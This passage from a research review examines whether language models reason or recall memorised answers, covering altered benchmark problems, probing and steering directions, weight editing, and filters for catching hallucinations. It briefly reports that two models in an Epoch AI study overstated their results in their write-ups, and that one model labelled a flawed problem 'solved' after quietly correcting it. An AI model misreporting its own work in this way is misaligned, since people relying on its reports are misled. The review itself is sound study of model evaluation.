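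In the altered version, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, the first can be either neighbour, and the third must be the other neighbour. That gives 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 ways, and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36.

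The original solution fails because sitting together is no longer enough. Three people can be arranged in six orders, but only two put the required person in the middle, so the new probability is a third of the old one.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that all three people must sit together, but ignored the order and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues gave it the problem 20 times, and it answered correctly half the time. They attributed only 30% of its wrong answers to ignoring the order. Someone who had never seen the original problem could make the same mistake, since "they must all sit together" is a natural simplification.

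Another example is better evidence of memory. The original problem is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation containing n²/4 and n/2. The altered version replaces these with n²/9 and n/3, and requires only the smallest n. OpenAI's o1-mini solved the new equation and found 10 and 13, both of which are solutions. In 5 of 20 attempts, it then gave both numbers, as the original problem required, instead of just 10.

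### Are the altered problems harder?

Huang and colleagues wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem. The original method still works on the simple version, which usually has different numbers, but not on the hard one.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
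| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

The two strongest models solved almost all the problems with new numbers, so they can't have been relying on memorised final answers for most of the originals. All five models did much worse on the hard versions. But Huang and colleagues meant these to need more difficult mathematics, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error, so some of the drop would have occurred even if no model had seen the originals.

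Changing only the numbers can also affect difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change the mathematical constraints of a problem. A quadratic equation that factorises neatly may no longer do so if one coefficient changes from 6 to 7.

MATH is split into training and test problems, and models should have trained more on the training problems. If memorization caused the drop in accuracy, the drop should therefore be larger on the hard versions of training problems. For o1-mini, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the hard versions of training problems and by 17 on those of test problems. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it fell by 15 and 13 points, respectively. This rough comparison gives little sign that memorization was the main cause, though both sets are public and models may have trained on both.

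Huang and colleagues also read samples of 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. For most models, fewer than 10% of errors on the hard versions repeated the original answer. A model that fails an altered problem may therefore have reasoned correctly about the original, rather than recited it, and made an ordinary mistake on a harder problem.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of difficulty by making the altered versions easier. The researchers removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after Friday, so no trick is needed.

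| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop was the smallest. People found the altered riddles easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' failures.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is better evidence of the effect of memory than a drop in the average score, because it links how well a model remembers each riddle to how well it answers that riddle.

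The comparison with people is less informative because the researchers left out answers from anyone who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen most of the riddles. People who know the horse riddle might also be quick to answer "Friday is his horse". The models also had to answer without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to how people now use them for hard problems.

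### Correcting the question

A model that sees a famous problem with one word changed may assume the user made a typo, and answering the usual version can then be helpful. If someone asks how long two cars driving apart will take to meet, they may well have meant "towards each other".

Yan and colleagues tested this with RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. Each pair contains an original problem and an altered version that the original method no longer solves. They ran the benchmark with and without an instruction telling the model that the problems were correct and that it should follow them literally.

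| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |

The instruction helped, so the models had probably been correcting some of the questions, but most of the drop remained. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 82% to 44%, because the model became too strict about the wording.

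The drop is as large as it is partly because Yan and colleagues picked original problems that leading models could already solve but didn't select the altered versions in the same way. Some drop would be likely even without memorisation.

The models did worst on altered problems that had no solution. Without the instruction, o1 recognised 14% of these as unsolvable and DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3%. However, an answer to an impossible problem doesn't show whether the model missed the flaw or noticed it and answered anyway.

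More recent models often notice such changes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had one change that made it impossible. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention that a problem might be flawed.

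In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The beam's left end should rise by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version, a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported it as "solved". The older Claude Haiku 4.5 used the impossible reading in its calculation.

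GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies, but they stated the flaw in all 12 and solved a corrected version in 11. Scoring replies only as "solved" or "cannot solve" would count these 12 as if the models had missed the change.

The choice of labels also mattered. Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models, both with the original labels and with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve". With the new label, the models also had to name and explain the defect. Three models completed the retest, and the table shows how many of the 30 impossible problems each one rejected.

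| Model | First test | Retest, same labels | Retest, "flawed" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23 | 12 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 | 9 | 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 27 | 30 |

Opus 5's score almost halved between tests with the same prompt, and Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model had changed or its scores varied that much between runs. The new label brought every model in the table to 30, but Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 then solved fewer of the valid problems.

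Yang and Wang generated their problems from random values, so the models couldn't have memorised the exact originals. Their experiment is better evidence of how models handle changed conditions than of recitation. It still weakens the inference from RoR-Bench, because a model can recognise that a problem has changed yet give the usual answer. Some researchers seek a more direct test by looking for directions in a model's hidden states that separate reasoning from recall.

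### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't recite the solution to a problem that no one has solved. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in early December. Under that conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously would also match it smoothly. The model's papers construct spaces that match it only continuously.

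The training data may have contained many of the methods the proofs use, but not the proofs. These results therefore rule out the view that models succeed in mathematics only by reciting solutions. Familiar methods may still have been essential, as they are for mathematicians. The main result on the Poincaré conjecture also has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers don't have to rely on whether the argument looks familiar or convincing.

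These successes don't show how reliable models are on ordinary problems. A model can settle an open conjecture with one correct proof, even after many failed attempts, but someone who asks a single question about a beam needs the first answer to be right. A model could produce a new proof and still respond to an altered riddle with the answer to the usual version.

Progress on open problems also varies by field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, but by September 2026 they had not fully solved any of the physics problems. Weakness in basic physics is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in each corrected physics test in the same paper when given four attempts.

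Inventing a way to train AI models is another kind of open problem, and researchers can compare a model's idea with a human's. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Similarly, when the AI company Prime Intellect ran research agents without internet access, none found a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled existing ones.

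Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method, and they did better. Knowing the method probably helped, but newer models may also be better researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how much that knowledge helped. For these models, the task was partly a test of recall, much as MATH-500 was for Qwen. Still, neither model fully solved the task, since knowing about a method doesn't guarantee being able to make it work.

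## Probes that try to separate reasoning from recall

Altering a problem doesn't always reveal whether a model recalled the original answer or worked it out. If these two processes leave different traces in the model's hidden states, a probe could tell them apart on a single question.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported a trace of this kind. They gathered questions that seemed to need reasoning, such as the value of (5+2)*3, and others that seemed to need memory, such as the capital of the USA. They ran each question through a model, recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer, and calculated for each layer

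*r* = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for memory questions)

This is a difference-in-means direction. Cencerrado and colleagues found a direction by the same subtraction and scored questions along it in the same way to predict correct answers.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups. If the reasoning questions are longer or contain more digits, *r* will reflect length and digits as well as anything about how the model finds its answers.

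### Labels for questions, not for answers

Hong and colleagues took reasoning questions from the school maths problems in GSM8K and their translations in MGSM. They took memory questions from PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about more and less popular subjects, and from the humanities part of the Chinese exam C-Eval. The multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro contained both kinds. GPT-4o rated each MMLU-Pro question from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as reasoning.

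The study covered the base and chat versions of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. In the middle layers of the base models, a single direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions across subjects, languages and question formats, so it can't just reflect whether a question is in Chinese or multiple-choice. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

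On MMLU-Pro, a question's position along the direction also correlated with GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.840 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for Mistral-7B. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence of a gradual scale from memory to reasoning, but a two-way split would also produce a high correlation. A direction that perfectly separated two equal groups but ordered the questions within each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. Ties among GPT-4o's ratings would raise that baseline.

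The ratings also partly reflect surface features. GPT-4o's instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with a number and one calculation would score 0.8. The instructions also included an example of a legal question that takes several steps of reasoning but scores 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities. A direction that mostly detected numbers could agree quite well with these ratings.

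A more basic problem is that the labels describe the kind of question, not how a model answered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have recalled many of its answers to MATH-500, but those competition problems would still be labelled reasoning. Conversely, a model may infer the answer to a "memory" question, for example by guessing someone's country from their name. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the labels. It scores each token of a model's written reasoning for the influence of memorised patterns, and the scores were higher for applied maths and formula calculation than for simpler tasks such as counting.

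### Steering along the direction

Hong and colleagues tested whether the direction affects answers by adding α*r* to the hidden states at one layer. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, and chose the size of α using a separate set of questions. The table shows accuracy with and without this addition.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
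|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1%, 48.3% | 33.4%, 35.6% | 24.2%, 33.5% | 49.0%, 53.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5%, 50.1% | 29.2%, 30.3% | 29.2%, 44.7% | 61.9%, 63.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8%, 43.6% | 30.1%, 30.9% | 20.8%, 21.7% | 35.1%, 36.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4%, 25.0% | 19.2%, 20.1% | 11.3%, 16.5% | 11.5%, 12.3% |

Steering helped in every case tested, though the large gains were all on MMLU-Pro. But the researchers gave the method each question's type and tuned the steering strength for the best result. Some of the gain might come from tuning alone. Tuning a random direction in the same way would show whether it does.

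They also picked 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had got wrong and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. One was about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. The model divided the speed by four, but when steered towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change. Accuracy on the 184 questions rose from 0 to 21%. Since the model had got all of them wrong, changing its answers couldn't lower its accuracy, and random guessing among ten options would get about 10% right.

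GSM-Symbolic puts new numbers into GSM8K problems. Steering models towards memory reduced their accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and slight steering even improved accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could rely on memory. This result is closer to evidence about how a model reaches its answers, because the two sets contain the same kind of question. However, a model may be less robust on the new versions, in which case any disturbance would reduce accuracy more there.

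Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show why it is worth comparing steering results with those from random directions. They looked for differences between three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B: deduction, generalising from examples, and finding the best explanation. Steering from one kind towards another corrected 40.0% of a small set of wrong answers, but random directions of the same length corrected 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction. The test had at most 15 questions, so it doesn't rule out a real effect.

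Sahoo and colleagues' probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. However, each kind came from a different dataset, and a probe trained to identify the dataset was also 100% accurate. When they removed from the hidden states everything that the dataset and format could predict, accuracy fell to chance. This was inevitable, because removing information about the dataset also removes the label. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning, and the experiment can't show whether it does.

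### Counting words works almost as well

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, applied similar checks to reasoning and recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The first comparison used math questions from MATH-500 and factual questions from PopQA, and question length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then built a fairer set of 400 questions, half from MATH-500 and GSM8K and half from PopQA and TriviaQA, with similar lengths in both halves.

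| What the classifier used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question length | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Word frequencies | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| One difference-in-means direction | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| All 1,024 numbers in the hidden state | 99.8% | 1.00 |

One direction separated the groups as well as a probe that could use the whole hidden state, which supports part of Hong and colleagues' claim. But a classifier that only counted words, giving more weight to rare ones, did almost as well. The groups differ in vocabulary. For example, a question about the total cost of some apples shares few words with one about a film's director.

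Nabi argues that hidden states carry more information than word frequencies, because they led to one error in 400 questions while word frequencies led to 16. The extra information needn't be about reasoning, since hidden states also reflect word order and topic. The direction also already had an AUROC of about 0.992 near the start of the model's 28 layers, almost the same as word frequencies. The model has barely processed the question by then, so the direction is probably detecting what the question looks like.

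### A direction that moves during training

If the direction did measure reasoning, developers could use it in training. Xia, Shi and colleagues used a direction like Hong and colleagues' in *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They calculated it before training and kept it fixed. During training, responses on the reasoning side could earn extra reward for differing from other reasoning responses, while responses on the memory side could lose reward even if they were correct.

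The method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 83.0%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra rewards helped, but they could have done so without measuring reasoning, for example by encouraging responses that look more like mathematics.

The method also assumes that the direction keeps its meaning while the model changes. Xia and colleagues argue that it should, because training includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Nabi checked this assumption by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. For each layer, Nabi calculated the direction separately in each version and measured their cosine similarity:

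cosine similarity = (*r*₁ · *r*₂) / (|*r*₁| × |*r*₂|)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.453 across layers, or an angle of about 63 degrees, and its lowest value was 0.173. The trained version's hidden states still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, so the information remained but the direction carrying it had changed.

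The old and new directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.453, still had a lot in common, since random directions in a space with 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. But training changed the direction much more than switching measurement methods did. Within the original model, the difference-in-means direction and the one a trained probe found had an average similarity of 0.85, although both could separate the groups perfectly.

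The old direction might still work after training. At a layer where the similarity is 0.45, the two groups' averages are still 45% as far apart along the old direction as along the new one, which may be enough to separate them. Using the old direction to classify the trained model's hidden states would test this directly. Nabi also didn't measure how far unrelated directions had moved, so the change may not be specific to reasoning and recall. The result is a good reason to recalculate a direction after training, but it comes from one very small model, one outside checkpoint and a single author, so it doesn't show how far directions usually move.

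### Calculating one answer and giving another

A reasoning–memory direction fits most naturally with a model that switches between reasoning and recall, or at least does less of one when it does more of the other. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf et al., 2025) tested the idea of a switch by training small models on problems that included some wrong answers. In one task, the models learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong sum. For example, the training data gave 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473, instead of 5485. A model can't calculate 7143 from those numbers, so it has to memorise it.

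Early in training, the models gave the correct sum even for problems they had only seen with a wrong one. They learned the wrong sums later, while still answering new problems correctly. If they had switched from calculation to recall, they would no longer have needed to calculate a correct sum such as 5485 once they had memorised the wrong one, 7143.

Du and colleagues examined the first digit of each memorised sum with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict from there. At layer 2, the lens showed the correct digit for about half of these problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the next layer, it showed the correct digit for roughly 0% and the memorised digit for roughly 100%. The model had partly calculated the right answer and then replaced it with the memorised one. When Du and colleagues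 supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly.

The other task involved relationships. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model must work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. If it has memorised a wrong name for this question, it doesn't need to identify Drew. But when the researchers erased information about the person in Drew's position from the hidden states, the models also became worse at producing memorised answers. The effect was smaller than on new questions, so the memorised answers depended only partly on the intermediate step.

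These results are hard to reconcile with a clean switch between reasoning and recall. They also make a single scale from one to the other misleading, because a model can calculate and recall on the same question. A probe that detected calculation would label the answer 7143 as reasoning, while one that detected recall would label it as memory, and each label would describe part of what happened. Psychologists faced a similar problem with recognition, which may draw on familiarity and recollection at once, and Jacoby addressed it by estimating the two separately.

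The main models had only four to eight layers and learned only these tasks, though a version of the addition experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Memorising wrong answers may also be a special case, because a model that has memorised a correct sum has nothing to override, and one that never learned to add would have no calculation to reuse.

### Finding memorised text in the weights

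Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined a model's weights instead of labelling questions. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights change in a particular direction.

For one memorised passage, some directions are very sharp, because a small change along them stops the model from reproducing the exact words. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first averages 0.1 and the second averages 1. Averaged over many passages, directions that matter for only one of them therefore look flatter than directions that matter for all of them.

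Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded, for each weight matrix, the main patterns in its inputs and in the gradients at its output, which show how the loss responds to that output. Each pairing of a gradient pattern with an input pattern corresponds to one component of the matrix, and its curvature is approximately

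curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the strengths of the two patterns. If the gradient patterns have strengths of 8 and 2 and the input patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 24, 8, 6 and 2, for a total of 40. The researchers kept the most curved components until they had 60% of the total, which in this example means only the first, and deleted the rest.

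They did this in three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B. Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorised training passages. Afterwards, it recited 3.4% of them exactly. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93% to 99% |
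| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

Most of this order is consistent with an edit that removed memory and spared reasoning, but the result for mathematics is not. Hong and colleagues use GSM8K as one of their main examples of reasoning, yet here the edit harmed maths more than factual recall. An error on a problem about sheep in three cities suggests why. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Giving the whole problem a single label would hide the fact that the model still used the right method and failed only at the addition.

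Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised its sums or calculated them with precise machinery that few other tasks use, because the edit would damage either one. The results on facts also don't fit a simple division between memory and reasoning. The model's accuracy on the leaders of bands hardly changed, while its accuracy on companies' chief executives, which were among the least frequent facts tested, fell by 78%. Curvature seems to measure how widely a component is used rather than whether an answer comes from memory, so a very familiar fact can survive the edit as well as a logical rule does.

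### The same question by two routes

In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fair test by labelling the model's behaviour rather than the type of question. They trained models to add four numbers, but to output a meaningless code whenever the last two numbers formed one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497. On new problems containing such a pair, the model sometimes gave the code and sometimes the correct sum.

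A model might answer 21 + 285 + 91 + 497 with a memorized code but give the correct sum, 894, when the first two numbers were swapped. The researchers collected such pairs and trained classifiers to tell from the hidden states whether the model was recalling or calculating. Because the questions in each pair were almost identical, the classifiers could not rely on differences in vocabulary or subject. They worked much better in later layers, and steering the relevant neurons in a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 model turned 92% of the recalled codes into correct sums.

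However, recall and calculation led to different answers in this experiment. A late layer has to represent the token the model is about to output, so a classifier could succeed by detecting whether that token was a code or a digit.

A convincing probe would have to distinguish reasoning from recall even when the question's wording and the answer are the same. Researchers could set up such a case with an operation that no model has been trained on, such as the "sharp" operation that Schunn and colleagues invented for human participants, in which 52 # 34 is 44. They would train one copy of a model to memorise the answers to a few hundred sharp problems without learning the rule, and another copy to learn the rule from other problems. Both copies would answer 44, the first by recall and the second by calculation. Researchers could confirm the difference with new sharp problems, which the copy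 that had only memorised answers should fail.

A probe could still succeed by detecting familiarity, because only one copy would have seen 52 # 34 before. To prevent this, the copy that calculates should see the same problems equally often but without their answers, much as Schunn and colleagues sometimes blanked the screen before people could respond.

A probe could also succeed by recognising which copy the hidden state came from. Adding a second invented operation, with the copies' roles reversed, would control for this.

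| | Sharp problems | Problems with the second operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy A** | Recalls | Calculates |
| **Copy B** | Calculates | Recalls |

If each cell has the same number of problems, a linear probe that detected only the copy, only the operation, or any weighted sum of the two would have an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, it would need to detect a signal common to recall in both copies. Both copies should start from the same model and receive as little further training as possible, since Nabi's results suggest that directions can move. Given what Du and colleagues found, it would also be safer to train separate probes for recall and calculation than to assume that more of one means less of the other.

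If a probe passed, researchers could try it on real problems. On MATH-500, it should detect recall much more often in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in Llama3.1-8B, which showed few signs of having memorised the problems.

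## Using familiarity to filter a model's answers

Researchers can't yet tell reliably from hidden states whether a model reasoned or recalled, but anyone who runs a chatbot still has to decide which answers to show users. A simple automated filter could pass answers about subjects that resemble the training text and block the rest, regardless of how the model reached them.

### What a perfect filter would miss

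Cheang and colleagues' counts for LLaMA-3-8B show how much such a filter could achieve. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and 1,406 associated ones, so 71.5% of its answers were wrong.

A filter that blocked every unassociated hallucination and nothing else would pass 3,506 + 1,406 = 4,912 answers, of which 1,406 (28.6%) would be wrong. That is a large improvement, but every remaining error would be about someone the filter classified as familiar, so better detection of unfamiliar names couldn't remove any of them.

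A real filter would do worse. At one setting, a detector that Cheang and colleagues trained on unassociated hallucinations caught 86.7% of them and passed 92.5% of correct answers. Associated hallucinations have internal states much like those of correct answers, so the detector might pass them at the same rate. If it did, with LLaMA's counts, about 41% of the answers it passed would be wrong, and it would block 263 correct ones.

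The filter would also catch a smaller share of the errors about popular people. In the most popular of the three groups of subjects, associated hallucinations made up 29% of errors (14 of every 48), compared with 16% overall. Famous people probably come up more often in chatbot users' questions than in this set, so the filter would miss a larger share of the errors those users see.

### How an overall score hides the problem

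A detector can have a high overall AUROC but a low score on associated hallucinations, because these make up only 16% of LLaMA's errors and the other 84% are unassociated. For example, a detector that scored 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would score about 0.85 overall.

That overall score changes with the mix of errors, even if the detector stays the same. With the mix for the most popular subjects, 71% and 29%, it falls to 0.81. If another filter has already removed all the unassociated errors, it falls to 0.60. A detector can therefore perform worse when used after another filter than it did when tested on a model's raw answers.

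Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately. Training one detector on both kinds of error doesn't solve the problem. In their tests, it lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

### Blocking good answers to new questions

A familiarity filter also blocks correct answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of 80 familiar questions right and 70% of 20 new ones. Blocking the new questions raises accuracy on the answers users see from 86% to 90%, but it removes 14 correct answers along with 6 errors. A stricter filter would block even a valid proof of an open conjecture, since no such proof was in the training text.

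The idea of using a second model to estimate how probable each input is, and refusing to answer when the probability is too low, goes back at least to 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained an image model on small photos of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, then tested it on photos of house numbers. They measured how surprising the images were to the model in bits per dimension, a measure similar to a language model's loss.

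New photos of the kinds of things the model had trained on averaged 3.464 bits, while the house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model assigned the house numbers a higher probability. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher probability to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how little the house-number images vary. Bland sentences can have low perplexity for a similar reason.

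Image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, have a related weakness. According to the 2022 familiarity hypothesis, they flag new kinds of object mainly because familiar features are missing, not because they detect new ones. If so, covering part of a familiar object should cause a false alarm, and a new object next to a familiar one should go unnoticed. Similarly, when a question asks about an obscure detail of a famous person's life, the name alone can produce a strong familiarity signal.

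New objects that closely resemble familiar ones are especially hard to recognize as new. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which an image classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it has learned. Claude made a similar mistake in its answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring won't solve the problem. Common detectors measure either how uncertain a classifier is about the label or how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Neither shows whether the input is new. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a distance score separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had never needed to learn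 how dogs differ from cats. Larger models and more data didn't remove the underlying problem.

Even a perfect novelty detector would not be a good filter, because some new inputs are easy to handle. A network trained on photos might only be able to answer "cat" or "dog". A cartoon cat and an aeroplane are both new to it, but a filter should pass the cartoon, because "cat" is still the right label, and block the aeroplane, because neither label is right. The invented zorbel problem is more like the cartoon, since it looks new but needs only ordinary arithmetic. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect new inputs were generally worse at detecting a model's mistakes.

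### When unusual text looks ordinary

Novelty scores can also rank inputs backwards in language models. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, scored each text by how far the activity it produced inside the small model Qwen3-0.6B was from the average for ordinary texts. "Unusual" meant different from a chosen set of ordinary texts, not absent from the training data. When the unusual texts were hate speech, the score had an AUROC of 0.444, slightly worse than guessing (0.5). A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 using the same measurements, so the measurements did contain useful information.

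The distance score failed because the hateful texts were close together. Suppose four ordinary texts have values of −6, −3, −3 and 12, which average 0, and every hateful text has a value of 2. If we pair each hateful text with each ordinary one, a classifier that treats higher values as more hateful ranks three-quarters of the pairs correctly. But a distance score gets every pair wrong, because the hateful texts are 2 away from the ordinary average and the ordinary texts are all at least 3 away.

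The reversal also appeared with toxic comments and irony, but not everywhere. In ten earlier evaluations, five scores were above chance and five were inconclusive. Saghir also found that some apparent successes were due to text length. One detector's AUROC for spotting spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the comparison used messages of similar length. These results are reasons to check both the direction of a filter's ranking and how well it works on texts of similar length.

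### Comparing several answers

An overseer can also wait for an answer and look for signs of trouble there. One popular method, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how much the meanings vary. In its simplest form,

semantic entropy = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀

where p꜀ is the share of answers with meaning c.

Suppose we ask a model five times where Obama was born, and it answers "Honolulu", "Honolulu, Hawaii", "He was born in Honolulu", "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois". These five wordings have two meanings, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is about 0.67. Five different cities would give 1.61, and five answers with the same meaning would give 0.

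Comparing sampled answers works well for Brenda Johnston, because a model that is guessing will probably name several cities. It fails if the model answers "Chicago" all five times for Obama, since the semantic entropy is then 0. When Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from LLaMA and scored their consistency, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.62 for associated ones. The method therefore has much the same weakness as reading familiarity from hidden states.

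Semantic entropy and familiarity suit different tasks. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, semantic entropy separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below the familiarity signal. It did better at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. On that task, the concentration of the model's activity did no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first word. This makes sense because the familiarity signal comes from the question alone, while semantic entropy depends on what the model answers.

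A good filter has a low error rate among the answers it passes. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* averages this rate over every possible cut-off, from passing only the top-ranked answer to passing them all.

| Model | Error rate with no filter | Average with familiarity probe | Average with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
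| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

For these three models, generating five answers and comparing them worked little or no better than a probe run once on the question. Semantic entropy's much better result on a fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, is unreliable because the grader counted most of that model's refusals as correct. No filter worked well on the questions Gemma did answer. The questions for all four models were about mostly obscure Polish subjects, which should favour a familiarity probe. Questions about famous people would be a harder test.

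### Probing the answer as the model writes

Semantic entropy is slow and awkward to use on long answers that mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model generates it. The probes are designed to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which the paper calls entities.

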